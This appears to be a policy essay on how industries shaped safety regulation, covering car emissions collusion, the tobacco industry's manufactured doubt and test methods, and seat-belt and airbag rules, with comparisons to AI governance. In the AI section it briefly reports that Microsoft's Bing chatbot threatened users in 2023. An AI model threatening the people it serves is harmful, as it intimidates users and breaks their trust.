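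But a research program does not need a rule that nobody may install a device until everybody agrees. Besides drivers, who had not asked for cleaner exhaust, the carmakers had regulators to consider. If one company fitted a device, California would see that it could require the same from the others. Agreeing on a date removed that risk. The same engineers, working in the same committee under the same contract, could share test results and decide when to act on them, so an outsider would have struggled to tell which they were doing. The 1982 judgment allowed joint research but forbade agreed dates. Hovenkamp distrusts agreements on timing, among AI developers too, because competitors who set the pace together will choose the most profitable one.

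### Deadlines written into law

In the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress set emission limits without first requiring an approved device that could meet them. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed, and 1976 cars had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than the average uncontrolled 1971 car. In July 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that nobody had yet identified the technology to meet the 1976 limit. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, and only if the carmakers had made good-faith efforts and the technology was still not available.

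In May 1972, the EPA administrator refused the carmakers' first requests for an extra year to meet emission limits, but a court sent the matter back to him. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his second decision, from April 1973, which granted the extra year but set interim limits. In California, those limits were strict enough to require catalytic converters on every new passenger car.

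| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1975 limit before the delay | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

All the carmakers still insisted that converters could not meet the full 1975 limits, but they no longer agreed on what was possible. Ford and General Motors thought they could put converters on some 1975 cars, and each proposed its own limits for California. Chrysler was reluctant to put them on any. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell engines that would produce even lower emissions without converters. Ruckelshaus could check one company's answer against another's, and he held Ford and General Motors to what they had offered. The decree probably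 contributed to this split, though a fixed legal deadline also gave each company its own reason to stop acting with the others. In the suits before Real, even the plaintiffs conceded that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy".

### Diesel exhaust, 2009–2014

The European Commission punished a similar arrangement in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Up to a point, injecting more makes the exhaust cleaner, but it also requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about the system. The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and shared an understanding of average AdBlue use. Each company then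 knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

This time there was a finding of guilt, because the companies admitted their part in order to settle. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission also told the companies that they could lawfully standardize the filler neck of the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. It cut the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development and did not fix prices or divide up customers.

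## Tobacco: research councils, state bills and test methods, 1953–1998

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the cigarette makers and their trade associations to release millions of pages of letters, minutes and plans. These files give evidence of what the companies intended, which outsiders never learned about the carmakers in the smog case. The files cover all four routes to a safety rule: joint research, a voluntary code, bills and standards committees.

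### The Frank Statement

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 an American group reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice had produced tumors. The heads of the big cigarette companies met in New York that month and consulted John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that it was better to support science, and use it to sow doubt, than to shun it.

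On January 4, 1954, the companies ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The signers called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products did no harm and promised to fund research through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Liggett & Myers was the only one of the six largest cigarette makers not to sign. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

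Its scientific director, C. C. Little, was a geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that sugar companies had set up in 1943 to fund research supporting their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Outside scientists applied for grants, and an advisory board of scientists chose which applications to fund. Much of the work was respectable. But Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who decided the government's racketeering case against the companies in 2006, found that most of it concerned the basic biology of disease and little of it tested whether cigarettes caused cancer. Separate funding for "special projects" went to researchers whom the companies' lawyers had helped to choose, partly with future lawsuits in mind.

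Kessler also found that the companies had an understanding not to do certain biological research on smoking in their own laboratories, though some of them broke it. This understanding restricted research into how much harm the product did, an earlier step than the installation dates covered by the carmakers' alleged agreement. A company that proved the danger would have damaged itself and all the others.

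The industry only had to make the safety of cigarettes look like an open question, not prove that they were safe, and each new grant helped. ASH's *The Smoke Filled Room* quotes a 1969 proposal in which the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product". The company saw doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and as a means of "establishing a controversy".

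In 1958 the companies created a second body, the Tobacco Institute, to handle lobbying and public relations in Washington. The boiler engineers had also separated technical work from lobbying, which helped keep the drafting of their code honest. In tobacco, the separation protected the research body's reputation, and lobbyists could then cite its continuing research as evidence that the science was unsettled. *Harmful Marketing* describes both bodies as organized to cast doubt on the evidence.

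The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, still wanted the companies' knowledge, so it invited industry representatives onto the Tobacco Working Group, which planned its effort to develop a less hazardous cigarette. The agency also needed the manufacturers' cooperation, since they would have to make whatever the group designed. It assumed that they knew things about the product that it did not, which was reasonable, and that they wanted safer cigarettes, which it could not easily check while it relied on them for product knowledge.

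### A voluntary code and a mild warning

In January 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule within days. That April the cigarette companies announced a voluntary advertising code. It barred advertisements aimed at people under 21 and health claims that its administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, had not approved. He could fine a company up to $100,000 but is not known to have done so. Lorillard left the code in 1966.

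*Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health*, by Saloojee and Dagli, lists voluntary codes among the ways the industry headed off strong legislation. The timing in 1964 fits this account, and there is written evidence of the motive for a later program. In 1991 Joshua Slavitt of Philip Morris wrote of an industry initiative on youth smoking that "the ultimate means for determining the success of this program" would be fewer laws restricting sales and marketing, and more laws that favored the industry. His test did not include a fall in the number of young smokers.

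The commission's final rule, issued in June 1964, would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, each pack carried the line "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The act barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on the pack, and it blocked compulsory warnings in advertisements until mid-1969.

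Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the companies lobbied for this single line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones on packs proposed in a South Dakota bill. They conclude that stronger warnings would have changed smoking behavior more. That is plausible but hard to measure, since no state got to try one.

In Carpenter and Moss's terms, whether the act was weak or strong capture depends on what would have happened without it. If the commission's stronger rule would have survived, the public would have been better off with no act, which would make it strong capture. But the industry disputed the commission's authority to issue the rule, and a court might have agreed. In that case the act looks like weak capture, since some warning was better than none.

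The act also helped cigarette companies in court. In 1970 Congress strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, but it also barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on cigarette advertising. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this provision prevented smokers from suing on the ground that later advertisements should have carried fuller warnings, though they could still sue for fraud.

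### State bills against city rules

Federal law did not stop cities from restricting where people smoked, and from the 1970s many did. These local restrictions were difficult for the industry to fight, partly because there were far more city councils than state legislatures to watch. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pressure from constituents outweighs lobbying and campaign money more often in local politics than in state politics. By 2001, 3,292 municipalities had ordinances restricting smoking, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012).

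The industry responded with a state law that took the decision away from the cities. "We could never win at the local level," former Tobacco Institute lobbyist Victor Crawford said in 1995, as quoted in Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017). He said the first priority had therefore always been to "preempt the field", ideally through federal law and otherwise through state law.

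Many of these bills looked like smoking restrictions, but they set weak statewide limits with many exemptions and barred cities from going further. Philip Morris also promoted an "Accommodation Program" that encouraged restaurants and hotels to provide for both smokers and nonsmokers. Internally, the company called it a "tactical weapon" in support of such bills in 22 target states, according to a company text on SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300* page. Steven Parrish, a Philip Morris executive, said in a 1995 speech that the company had "successfully passed preemptive legislation in 17 states" and wanted it in all 50, according to SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation* page.

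In public, the industry argued that business owners should set their own smoking policies, that local bans would hurt restaurants and bars, and that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field". It usually made these arguments through other organizations. In a 1994 presentation quoted in the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*, Tina Walls, a Philip Morris vice president, said that customers with fewer opportunities to smoke would smoke less, which would reduce profits. She added that the public didn't believe the industry's economic warnings because its past predictions had rarely come true.

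In January 1994 Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris sent the executive Geoffrey Bible a plan for statewide preemption in California. Merlo (1994) proposed suing the city of San Francisco, creating a "flurry of legislative activity" and putting an initiative on the ballot. The company worked in the state through front groups, and the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 11* includes an organizational chart of them. That November voters rejected the initiative by more than two to one. The legislature had meanwhile passed its own law, which banned smoking in most indoor workplaces and limited what cities could do. A study cited by Chakraborty and colleagues identified sixteen loopholes in the law and found that cities and counties had closed an average of six.

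Counts of preemptive state laws vary with the rules they include. From 1982 to 1996, 31 states enacted laws that preempted local rules on indoor smoking, sales to minors or tobacco marketing. Mowery and colleagues looked only at smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces and restaurants, and found that 18 states preempted local rules in at least one of these settings at the end of 2001. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal such a law. Eight others followed over the next decade, though North Carolina repealed its law only for some settings. New Hampshire added a preemptive law in 2003. At the end of 2011, twelve states had one.

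The federal target is zero, but 31 states preempted some kind of local tobacco rule in 2018, and the number was the same in 2023, according to the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and the District of Columbia that preempt*.

The effect of these laws on health is harder to establish. In 2001 preemption states averaged 35 local smoking ordinances and other states averaged 81, but the numbers varied so much between states that chance could explain the gap. People in preemption states were less likely to work in smoke-free workplaces, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance after Mowery and colleagues adjusted for region, cigarette taxes and other factors. Smokers in these states were significantly less likely to support smoke-free rules. Mowery and colleagues suggest that people come to accept such rules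 by debating them locally and living under them. But a state where smoking was already popular would also be more likely to pass a preemptive law.

Two other comparisons are more persuasive. An Oregon law blocked new local smoking restrictions but let existing ones stand, and nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers in the blocked communities had more of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than those in communities with restrictions. Repealing preemption also led to more local laws. Chakraborty and colleagues found that two Illinois localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after its repeal. In Louisiana, 21 localities passed such laws, all after repeal. Florida, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Tennessee had preemption throughout the 1999–2021 study period and no local smoke-free laws.

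### A smoking machine and a smoker

The tar and nicotine figures on cigarette packs came from a machine. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* describes the method of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which the machine takes a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar method in 1967. Both methods came from CORESTA, an industry-dominated research organization of tobacco chemists.

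The machine did not smoke as people do. Many filters have tiny holes that let in fresh air and dilute the smoke. The machine's holder left these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. Smokers who get too little nicotine also take more or larger puffs. A 1983 study in Philip Morris's files, listed in OxyRomandie's *Internal tobacco industry documents related to ventilated filters*, found that smokers denied blocking the holes although the researchers had watched them do it. A later Canadian method covers the holes and takes a 55-milliliter puff every 30 seconds, drawing more than three times as much smoke each minute as the earlier machine did.

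The companies knew that smokers could get more tar than the test machines measured. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold a brand called Barclay as having one milligram of tar. Its filter let in air through channels along the sides, and when a smoker's lips blocked them, the cigarette delivered about five milligrams. Philip Morris protested at ISO meetings for years that the reading was misleading. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes gave people more tar than they gave the machine. In 1989 the two companies agreed to develop a separate test for channel filters, which had given British American Tobacco an advantage, but to leave the test for ordinary cigarettes unchanged, even though it also understated the tar people got.

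ISO has a technical committee for tobacco, and each member country is supposed to present a balanced view of its interests there. Seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body. A Philip Morris employee wrote in a 1993 letter that the industry controlled both CORESTA and the ISO committee, and that it was best to do the technical work in CORESTA and then "have it endorsed by ISO". Health agencies took little part. When some government laboratories asked to join the experimental work in 1996, CORESTA's scientists planned to settle the methods first and then invite outsiders to help validate them.

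This influence became more valuable once governments began to regulate tar readings. A European directive of 1990 limited cigarettes to 15 milligrams of tar. Philip Morris had expected the limit and organized a team to harmonize test methods across 23 countries. According to a 1993 memo by one of its managers, the new ISO method lowered readings by about a milligram. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 milligrams to 14.5, under the limit, though the manager noted that "no product change ever took place".

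In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, Baker disputes the charge that the industry devised the method alone and changed it to suit itself, and accuses critics of quoting a few memos selectively. The method had a legitimate purpose, which was to rank cigarettes under identical conditions. When the Federal Trade Commission adopted it, the agency said the method did not measure what any person inhales. But manufacturers used the rankings to sell "light" and "mild" cigarettes to people worried about their health, who gained no protection by switching. ISO now lists the World Health Organization alongside CORESTA among the bodies that work with its tobacco committee.

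### Ventilation for smokers

The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, a professional society, sets the ventilation standard that many building codes adopt. Its 1981 edition required two to five times as much fresh air where people smoked as elsewhere. Philip Morris saw that building owners could avoid the cost of the extra ventilation by banning smoking. It persuaded an association of building-code officials to reject the standard. The national body that approves American standards also withheld approval after the tobacco industry and formaldehyde makers objected.

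The society's 1989 edition dropped the distinction and set rates, such as 20 cubic feet a minute for each office worker, that assumed moderate smoking. Richard Daynard, a law professor who campaigned against smoking, had asked to address the committee. Its chairman never answered and later said Daynard's presence would "just gum up the works". By contrast, a Tobacco Institute representative joined the committee that next revised the standard.

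That committee drafted an edition that assumed no smoking indoors. In 1996 Philip Morris sent employees and allies a 239-page briefing book on how to object, and the society received nearly 9,000 comments, far more than usual. In 1997, on a motion by a tobacco industry consultant, the society's board voted 24 to 0 to revise the standard piece by piece instead, which killed the draft. As in the steel conduit vote, the industry mobilized many people while staying within the rules. This time, the committee pursued the same change through separate amendments. In 1999 the society removed the allowance for moderate smoking, and Philip Morris appealed to the national standards body and lost. The industry had delayed a standard based on smoke-free buildings for most of two decades, but it did not keep smoking in the standard permanently, though exceptions continued for places such as bars and casinos.

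### The settlement and the racketeering verdict

States began suing the companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 52 state and territory attorneys general and the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over its first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion.

The agreement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and a body that funded research on indoor air. The companies could form new trade associations, but these had to keep minutes, and for ten years state attorneys general could inspect their records. The companies also promised not to collude to suppress research on smoking and health or hold back information about the hazards. The 1969 smog decree restricted what carmakers could agree on but left their association in place.

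The federal government brought its own case against the companies in 1999. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers, coordinating through the research council and the Tobacco Institute. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke does harm, and had falsely suggested that low-tar cigarettes were safer. She also found that they had marketed to young people while denying it, and had suppressed documents and research.

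The companies argued that their conduct had changed since 1998 and that the law protected what they had said to Congress and the public. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009 and held that the right to petition the government does not cover deliberate falsehoods. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which began to appear in 2017. She could not make them give up past profits, because the appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations.

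This is the clearest case of intentional capture so far. However, Kessler's findings concern fraud, and much of the industry's other activity, including the state bills and the comments on ventilation, was ordinary, legal lobbying. That lobbying was effective without anyone having to prove that the industry had made false statements about cancer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI researchers see the same methods in the debate over AI rules. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare calls in both debates for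 governments to wait for more evidence. They present unlabeled statements and ask readers which are about AI. A doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024, members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill wrote that the risks might justify precaution, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise."

The similar wording proves little about motive. By 1965 researchers had counted deaths among smokers for over a decade, and the Surgeon General had reviewed the results. By contrast, the California bill largely targeted catastrophes that had not happened, and someone with no stake in an AI company could honestly ask for evidence of those. Casper and colleagues accept that people call for evidence for many reasons. Their stronger point is that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for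 it may never get it. They therefore want early rules that require developers to document and disclose risks. A government can justify such rules before it knows how large the risks are.

Industry ties also don't determine what a person will argue. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The article later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Two of the five later worked on the California report, Fei-Fei Li as a co-lead and Percy Liang as an adviser. That report treats tobacco as a warning about what happens when companies keep their research on risks to themselves.

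The main objection to the comparison is that cigarette makers denied that their product was harmful, while several AI developers warn publicly about theirs. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette executive made a comparable statement in 1954. Bommasani and colleagues note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published frameworks with danger thresholds, and they say they are not suggesting that the companies share the tobacco industry's motives. AI also has large benefits, which complicate decisions about it in a way that did not arise with cigarettes.

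This objection rebuts the charge that AI developers are repeating the Frank Statement's denial, but it is weaker against the rest of the comparison. The Frank Statement also promised cooperation with public health officials, a promise worth little because outsiders could not check it. A company can warn about AI in general and still withhold an embarrassing result about its own product. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A company can also warn of danger while its association lobbies for a weak national rule that overrides stricter state ones. The developers' lobbying records are better evidence of whether this is happening than their statements.

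The history of tar readings may be the closest parallel to AI, and it holds even if no company denies any risks. AI safety rules are likely to rely on tests, and developers know the most about how to write them. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly tracked how capable the systems were. A developer could therefore report better safety scores by building a more capable model. There is no sign that anyone intended this weakness, but the smoking machine also began as a crude way to rank products. It became a serious problem when companies advertised the rankings as health information and governments wrote them into law.

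## Car crash safety: federal standards, seat-belt laws and automatic braking, 1966 to now

While the carmakers were studying smog together, doctors and engineers began to hold them responsible for crash deaths as well, which rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Traffic officials had long believed that careless drivers caused nearly all crashes and that cars were as safe as manufacturers could make them. Researchers who studied wrecks found that most deaths happened when the crash threw people against the inside of the car or out of it, so a better car could protect them whoever was at fault.

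In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. The industry's trade association has since fought over standards that would require airbags and automatic brakes.

### The 1966 act

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) tells the history of the act and the airbag dispute that followed. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, supported the book. He does not claim to be neutral, but he interviewed carmakers' executives as well as their critics.

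Carmakers had added safety features slowly. In 1956 Ford built its advertising around stronger door latches, padded dashboards and seat belts, and Chevrolet outsold it. Many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell", though some Ford executives thought they would have sold fewer cars without the campaign. In 1961 the big companies promised to fit anchorages for lap belts, but only after New York State passed a law on the subject.

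At a hearing in July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They said $1.2 million, in a year when the company made $1.7 billion in profit. General Motors later raised the research figure to $193 million. That winter Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the industry's designs.

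President Johnson's bill of March 1966 would have let the government set standards only after two years, and only if it found existing public and private standards inadequate. Leading senators wanted federal standards at once. The carmakers proposed to write voluntary standards themselves, in cooperation with a compact of state governments and with an exemption from antitrust law. Then the public learned that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The company's president apologized to him at a Senate hearing, and the Automobile Manufacturers Association soon dropped its opposition. Both houses passed the act unanimously.

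The Senate committee's report concluded that voluntary standards had largely failed. But the association's lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, had negotiated over the bill, and the carmakers found the result acceptable. The act preempted state standards that were inconsistent with the federal ones, so the companies did not have to build different cars for different states. It also required standards to be "practicable" and to specify how well a car must perform, leaving the design to the manufacturer. Critics of the industry also supported leaving the design to manufacturers, but this later let carmakers choose the weakest device that would satisfy a rule.

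The new agency, later named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967. Its head, William Haddon, was nominated six weeks before the draft was due. Congress told him to start from existing standards, which mainly meant the government's specifications for the cars it bought. Several of the first rules, such as the one on lamps, also incorporated practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional society whose committees included carmakers' engineers. States had adopted the boiler code in much the same way.

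Nader complained that the standards merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted, and an engineer who had long argued for federal rules resigned as a consultant in protest. The manufacturers complained that the standards were harder on them than on foreign companies. Haddon answered that he had gone as far as existing information allowed. He had so little time that he had to borrow most of the content, and much of the available material came from people who built or bought cars.

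### Airbags and the *State Farm* case

The first crash-protection rule required seat belts, but most people did not wear them. So in 1969 the government proposed passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. The two main kinds were the airbag and the automatic belt, which is attached to the door and closes around the occupant.

The passive restraint rule changed repeatedly over the next decade. As an interim measure, carmakers could install a device that stopped the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up, but drivers hated it so much that Congress banned such requirements in 1974. One transportation secretary suspended the rule in 1976 because he expected public resistance. His successor reinstated it in 1977, to cover all new cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries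 a year. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court counted about 60 official notices in the rule's history.

In October 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA rescinded the rule, though it still thought airbags worked. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but by 1981 they planned automatic belts for about 99 percent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached, so NHTSA could no longer predict that the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, would save many lives. The companies had chosen a weak way of complying, and the agency cited that weakness as its reason for dropping the rule. NHTSA had originally approved only automatic belts that could not be detached, but had changed its mind at a manufacturer's request.

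The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurance companies sued. Car insurers had to pay for accidents, as Hartford did with boilers. Albaum reports that State Farm's general counsel persuaded its chief executive by arguing that the rule would save lives and save the company money.

The carmakers' association, by then called the Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association, defended the repeal, arguing that courts should judge a decision to scrap a rule as leniently as a decision never to issue one. Defenders of the repeal also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough reason to drop it, and that requiring airbags would cause trouble in small cars and anger the public.

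The Supreme Court unanimously held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision made without adequate reasons. NHTSA could have addressed its concern about detachable belts by requiring airbags, but it had never discussed that option. The association's objections to airbags could not justify the repeal, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for reasons the agency gave. The justices also rejected the lenient standard of review, because the 1966 act treated revoking a safety standard like establishing one.

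By five votes to four, the Court also found that NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, since people who don't fasten an ordinary belt out of inertia might also leave an automatic one attached. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering airbags, and the agency could repeal the rule again if it could explain why.

The majority wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Even so, the repeal is only a partial case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. The government had reopened the rule because the carmakers were in financial trouble, and the result suited them. But Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on seat belts, pointed out that voters had elected a president of a different party, and thought an agency could properly weigh costs differently after an election. The Court's requirement that agencies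 give reasons limits how far an industry can benefit from such a change, whether or not anyone can prove that the industry caused it.

### The 1984 bargain

On July 11, 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring new cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically. It applied to 10 percent of each company's new cars from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988 and all of them from September 1989. The U.S. Department of Transportation would rescind the whole requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat-belt use by April 1, 1989.

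The laws had to meet minimum criteria, including a fine of at least $25 and exemptions only for medical reasons. A state also had to let courts reduce the damages an unbelted victim could collect. The department compared the options by estimating how many more deaths each would prevent per year than belts already did at 12.5 percent use.

| Protection | Deaths prevented a year (middle estimate) |
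|---|---|
| Airbags alone, in all cars | 6,190 |
| Airbags, with 12.5 percent of people also wearing lap and shoulder belts | 6,830 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 20 percent use | 750 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 70 percent use | 6,270 |
| Belt laws in all states, 40 percent use | 3,220 |
| Belt laws in all states, 70 percent use | 6,720 |

Belt laws cost far less than airbags and applied immediately to every car on the road, while airbags would spread only as people replaced old cars. But the department's figures assumed laws in every state, and its condition for dropping the rule could be met with a third of the population left out. Combining belts with airbags would also have saved more people than either alone. The department rejected a proposal for both, partly because the offer to drop the rule gave states a reason to pass belt laws.

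Insurers and consumer groups called the condition a "trapdoor". They calculated that laws in the 16 most populous states could trigger it.

### Traffic Safety Now

The carmakers set up and paid for Traffic Safety Now to lobby for belt laws state by state. New York had passed the first in 1984 after a campaign by a medical coalition. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, Traffic Safety Now was the main force behind nearly all the state laws that followed. Thirty-one states passed belt laws between 1984 and 1987.

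The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that opposes belt laws, put the cost of the campaign at $100 million. That figure comes from an opponent's editorial and may be too high. For comparison, Dole had announced a $40 million program to promote belts, half of it federal money, but Congress authorized only about $7.5 million.

Nader discussed the motive publicly in a column titled *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, which claimed that the chairman of General Motors was boasting in private that he would win over enough states within a year.

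Supporters of airbags could not easily oppose laws that would save lives, so they lobbied for belt laws that would not count toward the two-thirds. A representative of the National Safety Council said openly that it would seek laws worded to make clear they were not meant to overturn the federal rule. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20, below the federal minimum. Illinois barred courts from reducing damages. Massachusetts required automatic protection in all cars sold in the state if the federal rule lapsed. California added a clause revoking its law if the department ever counted it. A California insurers' association spent more than $280,000 on that law in the first half of 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol*.

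In September 1986 a federal appeals court observed that the seat-belt laws passed by then, in states with half the population, apparently did not meet the criteria. Too few states had qualifying laws by the April 1989 deadline, so the automatic protection rule took full effect that September.

James Burnley, the department official who had worked on the rule with Dole, later said the maneuver had dismayed them because the criteria existed to make the laws enforceable. Most states also let the police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Dole's criteria did not forbid this limit on enforcement, and the Transportation Research Board's history describes it as a compromise that made the laws harder to enforce and less effective than those in Australia and Europe.

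Belt use still tripled, from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987. In states that passed laws, it rose by more than 30 percentage points on average, though it often fell slightly within a year. NHTSA reported that by January 1995 every state except Maine and New Hampshire had a belt law.

The effect on deaths is less certain. The department estimated in 1984 that raising seat-belt use to about 40 percent nationwide would prevent some 3,200 deaths a year. The true number may have been lower, because people who buckled up only once the law required it were probably more cautious than those who still refused, and so less likely to crash. The campaign also wasn't responsible for all of the increase in belt use, since New York acted without it and all 50 states had already passed child-seat laws by 1985.

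Even with those deductions, the carmakers' campaign for seat-belt laws probably saved more lives in the 1980s than the automatic-restraint rule they were trying to escape, which at first covered only a tenth of new cars. Carmakers had favored belt laws for years, but they organized a national campaign only when enough of those laws would free them from having to install automatic restraints.

### How carmakers came to sell airbags

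By the time the condition failed, the carmakers' resistance to airbags had weakened. Ford told NHTSA in 1986 that it could put driver-side airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year, but not if it had to protect the front passenger automatically at the same time, so it asked for more time on the passenger side. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety persuaded his board to support the request, which helped convince skeptics in Congress. NHTSA agreed in 1987 and gave the carmakers until September 1993.

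Mercedes-Benz was already selling out of cars with airbags. In May 1988 Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, who had fought airbags for years, announced that they would become standard equipment. Based on a survey of manufacturers, the institute projected that the number of cars with driver-side airbags would rise from 480,000 in the 1989 model year to 3.3 million in the next.

Ford's caution about the passenger side proved justified. Its 1986 petition listed the danger to children sitting too close to the airbag among the problems it had not solved. By early 1996 passenger airbags had killed several children, and carmakers, insurers and government agencies jointly started a campaign to move children to the back seat. Regulators benefited from the industry's knowledge of its product throughout this dispute, but for most of that time they had little way to tell a real engineering problem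 from an excuse for delay. Ford's request was easier to trust because the insurers, who wanted airbags and had to pay for injuries, had examined it.

### Automatic braking by promise and by rule

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all the cars in the United States promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make the system standard on almost all their light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that the agreement would achieve this three years sooner than a rule could.

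The institute reported in December 2023 that all 20 carmakers had kept the promise, putting the system in at least 95 percent of the light vehicles they had recently built. Its studies found that cars with a warning and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as similar cars without them. Systems that could also detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

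Congress ordered a binding standard in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in the spring of 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes the standard's requirements, which go much further than the 2016 promise.

| | 2016 commitment | 2024 federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow down by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
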